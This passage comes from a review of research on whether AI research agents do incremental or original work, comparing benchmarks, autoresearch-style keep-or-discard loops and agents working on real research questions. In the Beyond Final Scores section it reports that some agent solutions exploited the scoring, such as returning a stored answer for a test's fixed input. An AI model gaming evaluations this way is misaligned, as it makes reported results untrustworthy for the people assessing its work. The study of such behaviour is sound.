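Much of the early excitement arose because reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work. Reviewers of the finished papers could see weak results and missing comparisons. Some AI proposals also called for more than the researchers could deliver. One called for native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer of the proposal saw as potentially a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, because human judges would have taken too much time and money. Researchers made this kind of substitution for six AI ideas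 and no human ones, although leaving those six out did not change the main results.

So a proposal can seem ambitious because it describes an expensive experiment, even if its question is ordinary. The study can't show whether humans would have picked bigger problems with more freedom, because Si and colleagues asked both the people and the agent for projects that fit into three months.

### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

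Newer models can beat human experts at the narrower task of choosing experiments for a problem someone else has set. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same kind of work on eight machine learning problems. The human or model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, so programming skill has little effect on the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

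Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much computing an expert and a model each need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed a little less than half the experimental computing time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary.

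The human standard was high because at least two experts attempted each problem and Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best attempt, although the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The model's advantage is recent. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet are weak evidence of what current models can do.

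Jaffe and Sherburn then had a language model with web search sort 540 submissions from 18 models into four classes by originality. "Tuned" submissions follow a known recipe, "composed" ones combine known parts, "modified" ones change the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contain a part that does not exist in the literature. None of the 540 was "invented", and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

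The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. This is the fairest comparison of incremental work so far, because the humans and models had the same problems, budgets and scoring rules. It suggests that these conditions lead to incremental solutions whoever does the work. But the human sample is small. If each of the 24 experts had made one submission and the true rate of invention were 10%, the chance of seeing no inventions would be about 8%.

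Agents still differed from human researchers in some ways. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model produced more than one modified submission in a sample of 30, which is below the human rate of 8%. The best human experts also measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to check for this variation, which makes it easier to mistake a lucky score for progress.

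The models also seemed to depend on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation data on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts did not attempt the harder version. *TasteVal* also provides no evidence about whether a model would choose a worthwhile problem.

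### Good designs for weaker questions

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, directly tested how AI models choose research questions. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, is named after James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former adviser. They showed 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, then had each model write 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics.

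AI graders and PhD candidates in American politics then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited work. They did not know which was which, and Hall and Myers chose human graders who did not know Snyder's papers well. For each pair, the graders decided which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

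GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's published designs only 9% of the time. Older models often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which makes it hard to separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Since January 2026, almost all new models have beaten Snyder's designs, often by finding natural experiments.

The questions improved much less than the designs. According to the Chinese news report on the benchmark, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on design, but no OpenAI model won more than half on the importance of the question. Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder on questions.

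Snyder's most cited papers are even harder to beat than accepted conference papers, so a model that wins 45% of the time against them may still propose better questions than most political scientists. The results are also imprecise because there are only 15 proposals. If each counts as an independent trial, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A model would then need to win about 75% of the time to be clearly ahead, and one that wins 40% of the time could be as good as Snyder.

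The human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better. Hall and Myers consider two explanations for the models' results. The models may lack a sense of what matters in political science, or question quality in the field may be too subjective to give them a target. Random grading alone would give every model a win rate of around 50%, which would not explain why all of OpenAI's models failed to exceed that level. The pattern could still come mainly from the AI graders.

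Experts can agree about research proposals under some conditions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Keeping only the judgments that the researchers felt strongly about left 92 pairs with a clear preference. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5. The proposals include methods as well as questions, so the model's weakness may lie partly in judging methods, not only in judging which problems matter.

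*IdeaTaste* had models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, which it judged against what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities in both the papers they cited and the ideas they stated. They therefore anticipated human research poorly, but this doesn't show that they were more incremental, because a model could score badly if its ideas were dull or if they were too unusual for anyone to have published yet.

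### Most human research is cautious too

Human scientists mostly stay close to established work. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied this in biomedical chemistry using 6.5 million article abstracts. They treated two chemicals as linked if the same article covered both, then checked whether each link had appeared in an earlier year.

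From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals in new articles repeated known ones. Another 12.4% connected known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical that was new to the literature. These shares hardly changed, although the number of possible new links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known links. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were missing opportunities, even though many of the possible links were surely worthless.

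The 85.8% figure is a share of links between chemicals, so it does not mean that 86% of articles were incremental. An article that covers ten chemicals contains 45 pairs, and if one pair is new and the other 44 are known, almost 98% of its links count as repeats. The figure therefore can't be compared with the roughly 90% of AI ideas that kept an existing question in Tang and Yang's study. The 85.8% figure also leaves out failed projects. If risky projects fail more often and go unpublished, scientists attempt more of them than appear in the literature.

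To see whether this caution made sense, Foster and colleagues compared the average citations of three kinds of article. Successful articles with new links get more citations, so researchers can fail somewhat more often when attempting them and still do as well on average. The break-even point is where the chance of success times the average citations is equal for all three kinds.

| Kind of article | Average citations | Chance of success needed, relative to the first kind |
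|---|---|---|
| Only known links | 8.38 | 100% |
| At least one new link, no new chemical | 11.00 | 76% |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

If a conventional project has a 90% chance of publication, one with a new link needs about a 69% chance to earn as many citations on average. Foster and colleagues think the real chance is probably lower, so a scientist who wants citations should usually choose the conventional project, but they have no data on failures to confirm this. They also find that prize winners explore new chemicals and new links more often than typical scientists, so the chance of exceptional recognition may explain why people take such risks.

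### AI tools and the human comparison group

Scientists who use AI also appear to concentrate on a narrower range of topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later accepted by *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, about 311,000 of which a language model identified as using AI methods. Hao and colleagues converted the papers into vectors and measured how wide a space equal-sized samples covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63% less space than those that didn't, and the pattern held in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

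Individual scientists had good reason to use these tools, since those who did published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. Of the possible causes of the narrowing that Hao and colleagues examined, data availability mattered most. AI methods work best in areas with plenty of data, so researchers who use them gather there. Fujimura's agent similarly kept returning to the same public satellite data.

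The study does not prove that AI caused scientists to change topics, since people already working in data-rich areas may have been more likely to adopt it. Shared vocabulary might also make the papers look more similar, because two studies of unrelated subjects can both describe a neural network. Most of the data come from the decades before language models, when scientists chose the questions and used AI mainly for analysis, but early results for generative AI are similar. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more cautious, treating AI's overall effect on scientific creativity as theoretically ambiguous because AI may make it easier to search nearby ideas while discouraging the search for more distant ones.

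If AI tools do narrow human research, they also make it harder to compare humans with agents. The human preprints in the 936-agent trial date from 2026, when many researchers had help from AI, so a small novelty gap could partly reflect human work becoming more like the agents'. Papers from before language models would avoid this problem, but their topics would be out of date. A better test would compare agents with researchers who work on the same problems without AI, as the experts in *TasteVal* did, but would let both choose the question.

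## Do starter code, fixed scores and short budgets keep the work small?

In *TasteVal*, neither the human experts nor the AI models invented anything when they worked on a fixed problem with a fixed score. The working conditions themselves may therefore keep research incremental. Three such conditions are common in AI research systems: the agent starts from a working program (starter code), it uses a single score to choose which changes to keep, and each experiment must finish within minutes or hours.

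### One edit, five minutes, keep or discard

Autoresearch combines all three conditions. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released it in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives an agent a small program that trains a language model on one graphics processor. The agent may not touch the file that prepares the data and measures the result, but it may change anything in a second file, which contains the model and the training code. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file. The agent then repeats five steps:

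1. It chooses a change, based on the code and earlier results.
2. It edits the training code.
3. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
4. It runs a fixed test of how well the model predicts unseen text. The result is in bits per byte, and lower is better.
5. If the result has improved, it keeps the change and continues from the new version. Otherwise it goes back to the old version.

In *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), the result has to be strictly better, so a tie counts as a failure. If the program crashes, the agent gets a limited number of attempts to repair it.

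Karpathy fixed the training time at five minutes so that experiments would be comparable whatever the agent changed. An agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. But the loop selects the best model after five minutes of training, so it would reject a larger model that learns slowly at first and overtakes the old one after an hour.

Still, some gains from short experiments carry over to larger models. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Those changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

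Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of programs that search automatically for better model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker than autoresearch, which uses a language model that can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. If so, the agent is free to redesign the whole model, and its constraint is the rule for deciding which changes to keep.

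### A redesign that the loop never finishes

In a hypothetical example, a program scores 80.0, where higher is better. A redesign would raise the score to 84.0, but it needs four changes, and the program performs worse until all four are in place. For instance, a new component might work badly until the agent also adapts the learning rate, the starting values and the order of the data.

| Version of the program | Score | What happens in the loop |
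|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 80.0 | The agent starts here |
| With change 1 | 79.2 | The agent tests it and discards it |
| With changes 1 and 2 | 78.5 | The agent never tests it |
| With changes 1, 2 and 3 | 79.6 | The agent never tests it |
| With all four changes | 84.0 | The agent never tests it |

Suppose that one small tweak in ten raises the score by 0.1. After a night of 100 experiments, the agent has kept about ten tweaks and raised the score from 80.0 to 81.0. Its log contains steady gains and one failed experiment with a new component, but no sign that 84.0 was within reach.

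The agent could get past the rule by making all four changes in a single edit. If it has a 70% chance of coding each change correctly, the whole edit has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of working. At least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 75% of the time. But the agent can't tell from a failed attempt's score which of the four changes was wrong, and each attempt takes an experiment it could have used for a tweak. The rule therefore discourages a redesign, but an agent that plans ahead and persists can still complete one.

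### What agents build when only the score counts

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents produce under such conditions. The study gave seven models 36 tasks, such as training a small model, speeding up a database operation or solving a puzzle. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor program, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and an automatic test that compared the result with an expert's solution. The agents did not have to discard every change that failed to help, as Karpathy's rule requires, but only the test score counted.

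Every model attempted every task three times. Li and colleagues kept the highest-scoring attempt for each model and task, which gave them 252 solutions. They had Claude Opus 4.8 sort these into eight categories using the code changes and the agent's notes, then checked every solution in the "novel" category by hand.

The largest group of solutions, 44.0%, combined two or more known techniques. Only three solutions (1.2%) were still novel after the manual check. Another 16 (6.3%) exploited the scoring, for example by working out the test's fixed input and returning a stored answer. Half of these exploits came from GPT-5.5, making up 8 of its 36 best solutions. The remaining solutions mostly did things like adjust settings, change the training data or replace a crude method with a textbook one.

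The three novel solutions were quite different from each other:

- GLM-5.2 designed a circuit that compares numbers without needing any spare bits for intermediate results. It combined gates that swap two bits depending on a third with a standard way of writing logical formulas.
- Kimi K2.7-Code had to predict the next frame of a video. Its solution estimates how things in the picture are moving, shifts the previous frame accordingly and then corrects what is left over.
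- LongCat-2.0 discovered that a few bits in the layers that rescale a neural network's signals form a bottleneck for the whole network.

All three solutions combined familiar components with a new insight into the particular task. The models that produced them, GLM-5.2, Kimi and LongCat, ranked second, fifth and sixth by average score, but three cases are too few to show which models are more inventive. Most of the research team works at Meituan, which develops LongCat, so outside reviewers would have been better judges of LongCat's solution.

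The figure of 1.2% is imprecise and may be too low. Even if the 252 solutions were independent, the true rate could be between about 0.2% and 3.4%. Li and colleagues checked only the solutions that Claude had called novel, so they could have missed novel ones among the rest. They also looked only at the highest-scoring of three attempts, which excludes any original approach that scored worse than a conventional one. On the other hand, their rules counted a whole solution as novel if any part of it was, which should have made novelty easier to find.

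Nobody asked the agents for novelty, so combining known techniques was sensible. Li and colleagues caution that their result describes this kind of optimization and may not extend to open-ended science. The study also has no human solutions classified the same way for comparison. In *TasteVal*, most of the experts' submissions also combined known parts.

One case from the study resembles the invented redesign. While speeding up a cryptographic calculation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried a stronger algorithm once, found it slow and gave it up. Li and colleagues then restarted the agent from the same code without its memory or notes. It tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the original agent. This case was an exception. Across 32 tasks, keeping the memory improved the next version on average for six of the seven models, often because the agent avoided a real dead end.

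### Different tools and a prompt for larger changes

Replacing the scaffold made little difference to scores, which suggests it was not holding the agents back. Li and colleagues ran three of the models with up to three coding tools: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and the model developer's own tool. For each model, the average of its best scores changed by at most 0.035 on a 0-to-1 scale. Average scores over all three attempts changed slightly more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi, mainly because some tools made its results more consistent.

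The overall averages don't show the larger differences between types of task. GPT-5.5's best score on programming graphics processors was 0.722 with Claude Code and 0.476 with OpenAI's own Codex, though this comparison covers only four tasks.

This experiment gives little evidence on whether starting programs, tests and time limits keep ideas small, because Li and colleagues changed the coding tool and kept those conditions the same. They also compared scores and did not sort the solutions from the other tools by novelty.

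In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 watched LongCat-2.0 work on three tasks and revised the agent's scaffold, including its instructions, in four rounds during the work. The revised scaffold reminds the agent after every five saved versions to check whether progress has stalled and, if so, to try a larger structural change. On one task, which involved choosing the right tool for a request, the agent had been refining a Python program. After the reminder, it rewrote the program in C, a much faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

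The agent was evidently capable of a larger change than it had been making, but rewriting a slow program in C is a standard technique, so the change was not original. The revised scaffold also included instructions to find out what the test rewarded and to protect the agent's best version, so the reminder may not fully explain the result. Average scores rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used for the revision and by 0.06 on similar tasks, with no clear gain on other types of task.

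### Searching for the right telecom document

In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) of Nokia Bell Labs tested autoresearch on a problem with more room for original choices. When a telephone network has a fault, an engineer files a ticket, and a search system has to find the document that explains how to fix it. The researchers had about 250,000 tickets and nearly 300,000 technical documents. An agent could change how the system represented a document, which examples it learned from and what kind of model it used.

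Without guidance, the agents mostly adjusted standard settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. The adjustments often looked arbitrary. For example, one agent raised the maximum document length from 256 to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words) without checking how long the documents were.

| System | First result correct | Correct document in the first ten |
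|---|---|---|
| Standard model, trained by people | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Combination of several models, built by people | 25.1% | 46.1% |
| Best system found by an agent | 34.3% | 63.0% |
| Nokia's best system, built by people | 38.0% | 78.3% |

Nokia's best system uses three techniques that no agent tried. It generates additional training examples, combines several models, and reorders the initial results. In some runs, the documentation described these techniques, but the agents ignored them and kept improving a single model.

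The setup may explain part of this. Min and colleagues gave the single agents a list of variables covering the documents and training examples so that they would look beyond standard settings. The agents then mostly switched between the options on the list and wrote little new code. The researchers had left Nokia's three techniques off the list to see whether the agents would discover a new system themselves. An agent that treated the list as its whole task would never have tried those techniques. But agents without such a list adjusted the learning rate, so working without one did not lead to bolder work either.

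Small adjustments achieved 79% of the improvement from the standard model to Nokia's best system when only the first result counted, and 60% when the first ten did. The work took 10 weeks, compared with about 10 months for the human-built systems. Min and colleagues stress that this was not a controlled comparison, because the agents started with code, data and tests that people had prepared.

The best system came from a single agent after 17 experiments. In the longest run, a team of agents completed 132 experiments, and its system found the right document first 26.5% of the time. There were only eight runs, and they differed in several ways, so they don't show that more experiments are useless. The runs used Claude Sonnet 5, Cursor Composer 2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, and stronger models might behave differently.

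### What starter code does to The AI Scientist's ideas

Starter code can also restrict an agent before it has its first idea. When Beel and colleagues tested the system for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), they expected to give it only a prompt. They had to write a specially formatted program that loaded the data and trained a model, write a second program to draw the graphs, and supply example ideas. They concluded that this requirement "significantly limits the autonomy" of the system.

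Lu and colleagues described the same version as "free to explore any possible research direction" once it has the starter code. Both descriptions are partly true. The system can rewrite the code, and it often added measurements and graphs missing from the original program. But the prompt confines its ideas to the supplied code and data. If the program predicts film ratings, the system can choose among many ways to predict them, but it can't decide to study something else.

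The time limit also favors smaller experiments, because shrinking an experiment is often the simplest way to fix a timeout. If an experiment takes too long, The AI Scientist sends the error to its coding assistant, which can revise the code and try again up to four times.

The supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* includes example ideas and papers from both this version and the template-free one, but comparing them may not isolate the effect of starter code. For the template-based mode, the system's developers analyse in depth "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", a paper that changes how an existing type of image-generating model removes noise. For the template-free mode, they print an idea written for the ICLR workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative and surprising results. The workshop's theme could have influenced that idea as much as the missing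 starter code did.

The two modes also have different prompts, search methods and time limits, and the template-free prompt still asks for work that builds on an existing codebase. Zou and colleagues ran both versions' search methods with the same starting code, language model and code editor. The newer version's method improved the programs by 0.193 on average and the older one's by 0.132, on a scale where 1 usually means the largest possible range. The search method therefore affects the results even when the starter code is the same, so differences between the two modes' ideas can't be attributed to starter code alone.

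Starter code clearly limits the subject and the data. Whether it also makes an idea more incremental within those limits is less certain. A person given the same film recommendation program might also propose a known technique to make it faster.

### Can original work come from the same starting point?

The tasks in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) help answer this question because researchers had already produced new methods from much the same materials. *ResearchGym* used five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. It removed the new method from each paper's code but kept the data, the tests and the older methods used for comparison. An agent then had to propose its own method and beat the older ones.

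An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded in only one of 15 runs, although in a single run it also did better than the original paper's method. In all five papers, researchers had found something new with the same data and tests. Starter code and a fixed score therefore don't rule out original research.

The comparison is unfair to the agents. Garikaparthi and colleagues selected papers whose authors had succeeded and left out everyone who had tried to improve the same methods and failed. The original authors also had much more time. On one task, the agent was limited to 12 hours and $10 in model usage.

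More time might not have been enough. The GPT-5 agent's performance levelled off after about nine hours, and Garikaparthi and colleagues describe it as impatient and too confident in weak hypotheses. But the agent was also reaching limits on how much text it could process, so the plateau does not prove it had run out of ideas.

Some agents don't use all the time they have. Li and colleagues gave agents at least two hours for every task and told them to use the full period, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 70 and 66 minutes per task. A longer deadline would probably have changed little for these two.

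However, a longer deadline doesn't necessarily allow longer experiments. An agent with six days, like those Kirgis and colleagues studied, can attempt more and larger projects. But if each experiment must still finish in five minutes, the extra days only allow more of them, and the agent still can't test an idea that needs a week of training.

The designers of benchmarks also remove large projects before any agent starts. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers and excluded theory, surveys and analysis, papers without public code or data, and experiments that needed too much memory. They picked five of the 90 papers that remained. Zou and colleagues required every experiment to finish within 40 minutes on one GPU. These rules make the studies affordable, but they also prevent agents from choosing purely theoretical questions or experiments that need a lot of computing.

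### When small steps are the better choice

Accepting only improvements can be a good strategy. In the invented example, one tweak in ten adds 0.1 points, so the average gain is 0.01 points per experiment. Suppose a redesign takes four experiments to test and adds 4 points if it works. If one redesign in 100 works, the average gain per experiment is 4 / (100 × 4), which is also 0.01 points. Redesigns are twice as productive as tweaks if one in 50 works, and half as productive if one in 200 works.

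Once the easy improvements run out and only one tweak in 50 still works, tweaks add 0.002 points per experiment, which is less than even the redesigns that succeed one time in 200 add. It can therefore make sense to start with tweaks and switch to larger changes once progress stalls.

Zou and colleagues tested this idea by comparing six ways of searching for improvements on 18 machine learning tasks. Every run used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, with a limit of 100 experiments. They then divided the tasks into nine where improvements were plentiful and nine where they were scarce. They also built AdaptiveSearch, which follows the autoresearch rule until progress has stalled for about 50 experiments and then explores up to three branches. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others, and a change of settings does not count as a different mechanism.

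| Average improvement | All tasks | Plentiful improvements | Scarce improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| Template-free AI Scientist | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| AdaptiveSearch | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |

Autoresearch came first on tasks where improvements were plentiful but sixth of seven where they were scarce. The template-free AI Scientist, which can return to several earlier versions of a program, did almost twice as well on those harder tasks. This fits the invented example, in which an agent has to continue from a version that looks worse.

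The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Two of the nine tasks with scarce improvements account for nearly all of the gap between autoresearch and the template-free AI Scientist. A difference of 0.27 on a single task would be enough to produce AdaptiveSearch's overall lead of 0.015, and the template-free AI Scientist's results on one continual learning task varied by more than 0.27 between runs.

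Zou and colleagues also divided the tasks after seeing the results. Their measure adds up the improvements over the original program and divides the total by how far the code had moved from that program. It ignores every change that failed to beat the original, so it reflects the size of the gains more than how often an agent finds one. A task where most changes fail but one in a hundred produces a huge gain could therefore count as having plentiful improvements.

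Another result suggests that autoresearch can move far from its starting code. Zou and colleagues measured the greatest distance between the original code and any version the agent tried. Autoresearch ranked third of the six original methods and went more than twice as far as OpenEvolve, which maintains a varied population of programs. Many small accepted changes can add up to a large one. However, the measure includes versions that the agent discarded, and a program may count as more distant just because it is longer. A large distance also doesn't show whether the agent tried a new idea or only wrote a lot of new code.

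Developers also have practical reasons for a tight setup. Karpathy restricts the agent to one file so that people can review its changes. *Jr. AI Scientist* (2025) starts from a baseline paper to raise the quality of its research, much as a new doctoral student often begins by improving on a supervisor's earlier paper. A tight setup can therefore make the work better even if it also makes it less ambitious.

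### How to separate the setup from the agent

To find out how much the setup matters, researchers would have to change one condition at a time. One experiment could give the same model the same research area and total budget in every run, but starter code in only half of them. A second could keep the starter code and compare a five-minute limit on each of the model's experiments with a one-day limit. A third could compare an agent that must discard every failed change with one that may develop a failed change for several more steps.

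An experiment comparing these setups would have to measure how ambitious the research is rather than how well it scores. Experts could judge both the ideas the agent considered and the one it pursued, without knowing which setup it had used. If the agent considered bold ideas under every setup but pursued them only when it had more time, the time limit would be the likely cause. If it never considered bold ideas, the cause would probably be the model or the prompt.

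Such an experiment would need about 200 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in ambitious projects from 10% to 20%. Each group would cost $3,000 at the first AI Scientist's $15 per paper, or $600,000 at the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each question.

The existing comparisons only partly answer this question. Zou and colleagues changed only the search method, but they measured improvement in the score. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of faster processors, but they measured the quality of Codex's papers rather than their ambition. Fujimura's run with limited storage and computing suggests that such limits can influence an agent's choice of topic, but Fujimura also changed other instructions between runs.

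Human researchers should work under each setup too. If starter code and a five-minute limit made their projects as modest as the agents', the setup would explain most of the incremental work. If they still pursued larger ideas, as the *ResearchGym* papers did with more time, the agents' habits would need a separate explanation.

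## Do agents drop ambitious ideas even with ample time and money?

Kirgis and colleagues tested two agents in what they call a shadow evaluation, in which researchers grade an agent's answer to the question behind their own unpublished paper. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage, but both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. This suggests that short budgets are not the main reason agents do small projects.

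### Two questions and two rejections

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a group at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

The other, from Viet Nguyen's group at the University of Toronto, required an alarm for prior-fitted networks (PFNs). A PFN takes a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Its accuracy can fall unnoticed when the new rows differ from the examples. The alarm had to detect harmful differences, ignore harmless ones, and use the PFN's internal workings.

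The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. In pilot runs, agents had settled on an approach too soon, so Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for 48 hours before writing. An agent could stop exploring early if a subagent (a helper it starts for a single job) judged the exploration sufficient.

The human authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the PFN paper 1 out of 6, but they liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas.

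### From a bold claim to a negative result

The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods. The first method gave some basic positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had hoped to show that training a trait into a model also changes behaviour that the training did not cover, but it dropped the claim after one early test found no such effect. It then used much more compute to repeat the negative result on models of several sizes.

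The PFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could exist. AI reviewers recommended a weak reject in each of ten rounds of revision.

Both agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, an author of the human personality paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The personality agent used just over a third of its model budget and the PFN agent about 40%.

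Kirgis and colleagues describe both runs as the same failure. The PFN and personality agents did both reject ideas too quickly, but only the personality agent also accepted one too quickly, ending its search for a method after an early positive result.

### How weak tests leave the weakest idea

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. Suppose a change to a model raises the rate of some behaviour from 50% to 60%. Comparing 20 answers from each version would detect the difference only about 10% of the time, while comparing 400 from each would detect it about 80% of the time. A negative result from the small test is therefore almost no evidence against the effect.

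Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents tested their most ambitious hypothesis first. This order favours ambition when the tests are good, because the boldest idea gets the first chance to succeed, but it can work against ambition when the tests are weak. In the invented example below, an agent has three correct ideas and keeps the first one that passes. Bold claims are harder to demonstrate in a quick experiment, so they pass less often.

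| Idea | Chance of passing a quick test | Chance that the agent keeps it, using quick tests | Chance that the agent keeps it, using tests with 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Moderate | 40% | 32% | 9% |
| Modest | 90% | 43% | 1% |

With quick tests, the agent ends up with the modest idea more often than either of the others. It rejects all three in 5% of cases.

This result also depends on the agent never retesting an idea that failed. If it retested the ambitious idea with 90% power after the quick test failed, it would keep that idea 92% of the time. The agents in the study had the money for second tests, and they could have given the question to a subagent without the earlier failures in its context. They often used subagents for other jobs but rarely to start again.

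More computing power would not have fixed every weak test. The personality agent's experiment failed to produce harmful behaviour, and in a review of its paper, Africa blamed this largely on the small training texts, which the agent had written by hand or generated with a model. Larger models trained on the same kind of text would have had the same problem.

### Were the abandoned ideas any good?

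The human-written paper *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm that the agent had argued could not exist. The method briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay accurate on some labelled reference examples while disagreeing with its own earlier predictions on the new rows. These two goals conflict when the new rows resemble the examples, which keeps the error on the examples fairly high. They conflict less when the new rows are very different, so the error drops further, and an unusually low error sets off the alarm.

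Across 14 datasets and two PFNs, the alarm matched or beat 15 existing methods at detecting harmful changes. It is mathematically guaranteed to detect a change only in extreme cases, so the evidence for ordinary cases comes from experiments.

However, Nguyen agrees in a review of the agent's paper that the internal signals the agent tried don't work. So the agent was probably right to drop them and wrong to conclude that nothing else would work. The PFN run is therefore a better example of an agent ending its search too early than of a weak test eliminating a good idea.

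The personality run fits the weak-test explanation better. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained small add-ons that strengthen or weaken five standard personality traits, such as agreeableness. The add-ons also changed behaviour related to safety. In one model, for example, lowering agreeableness increased compliance with harmful requests. So training a trait can affect other behaviour, as the agent had first hoped to show. But the agent studied different traits, including formality and cheerfulness, and used a different training method, so its negative result may have been correct for those traits.

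In both cases, people had already found an answer good enough to submit to a leading conference. The study therefore leaves out questions where dropping an ambitious idea early would have been wise.

### A second model spends the whole budget

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the PFN experiment with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This time, the software restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It used most of the money to try one hypothesis after another and began testing a candidate at larger scale only when little money was left. It did find a dataset with real rather than artificial changes, but its experiments were still too weak, and it again reported a negative result.

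The evidence is limited to these three runs and two pilots, and no human researcher was tested under the same conditions. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could affect how they read the logs. A software fault reset the PFN agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two papers were similarly poor.

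The agents also had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. People set the questions, so the study shows how agents narrow an ambitious question but not whether they would choose one.

### Ten weeks of changes to one design

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed a single agent for ten weeks as it ran about 100 experiments on the design of an image-recognition model. The model had an unusual design that compares computed features instead of image regions, so the agent could not rely on standard recipes. As in autoresearch, the agent made one change at a time and kept it only if accuracy improved.

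The first change accounted for 21.4 of the 26.9 percentage points that the agent gained on its first dataset. Most later gains were fractions of a point. In the second and third phases, the agent built every proposal on the current best version and never returned to an abandoned one.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this pattern mainly to the rule for keeping changes. They point out that the share of proposals that changed the code, and not just the settings, rose from 5% to 76% during the first phase, when people gave the agent access to the literature, let it edit code and encouraged new mechanisms. Because these conditions changed together, the study can't show which one mattered most.

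They also write that after a bold idea failed, the agent made only small proposals for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold one, and they attribute this habit to the model itself. They identified the habit by reading the agent's log and rated its likely causes on a scale of one to three dots. They did not report how often it happened or compare it with what the agent did after other failures.

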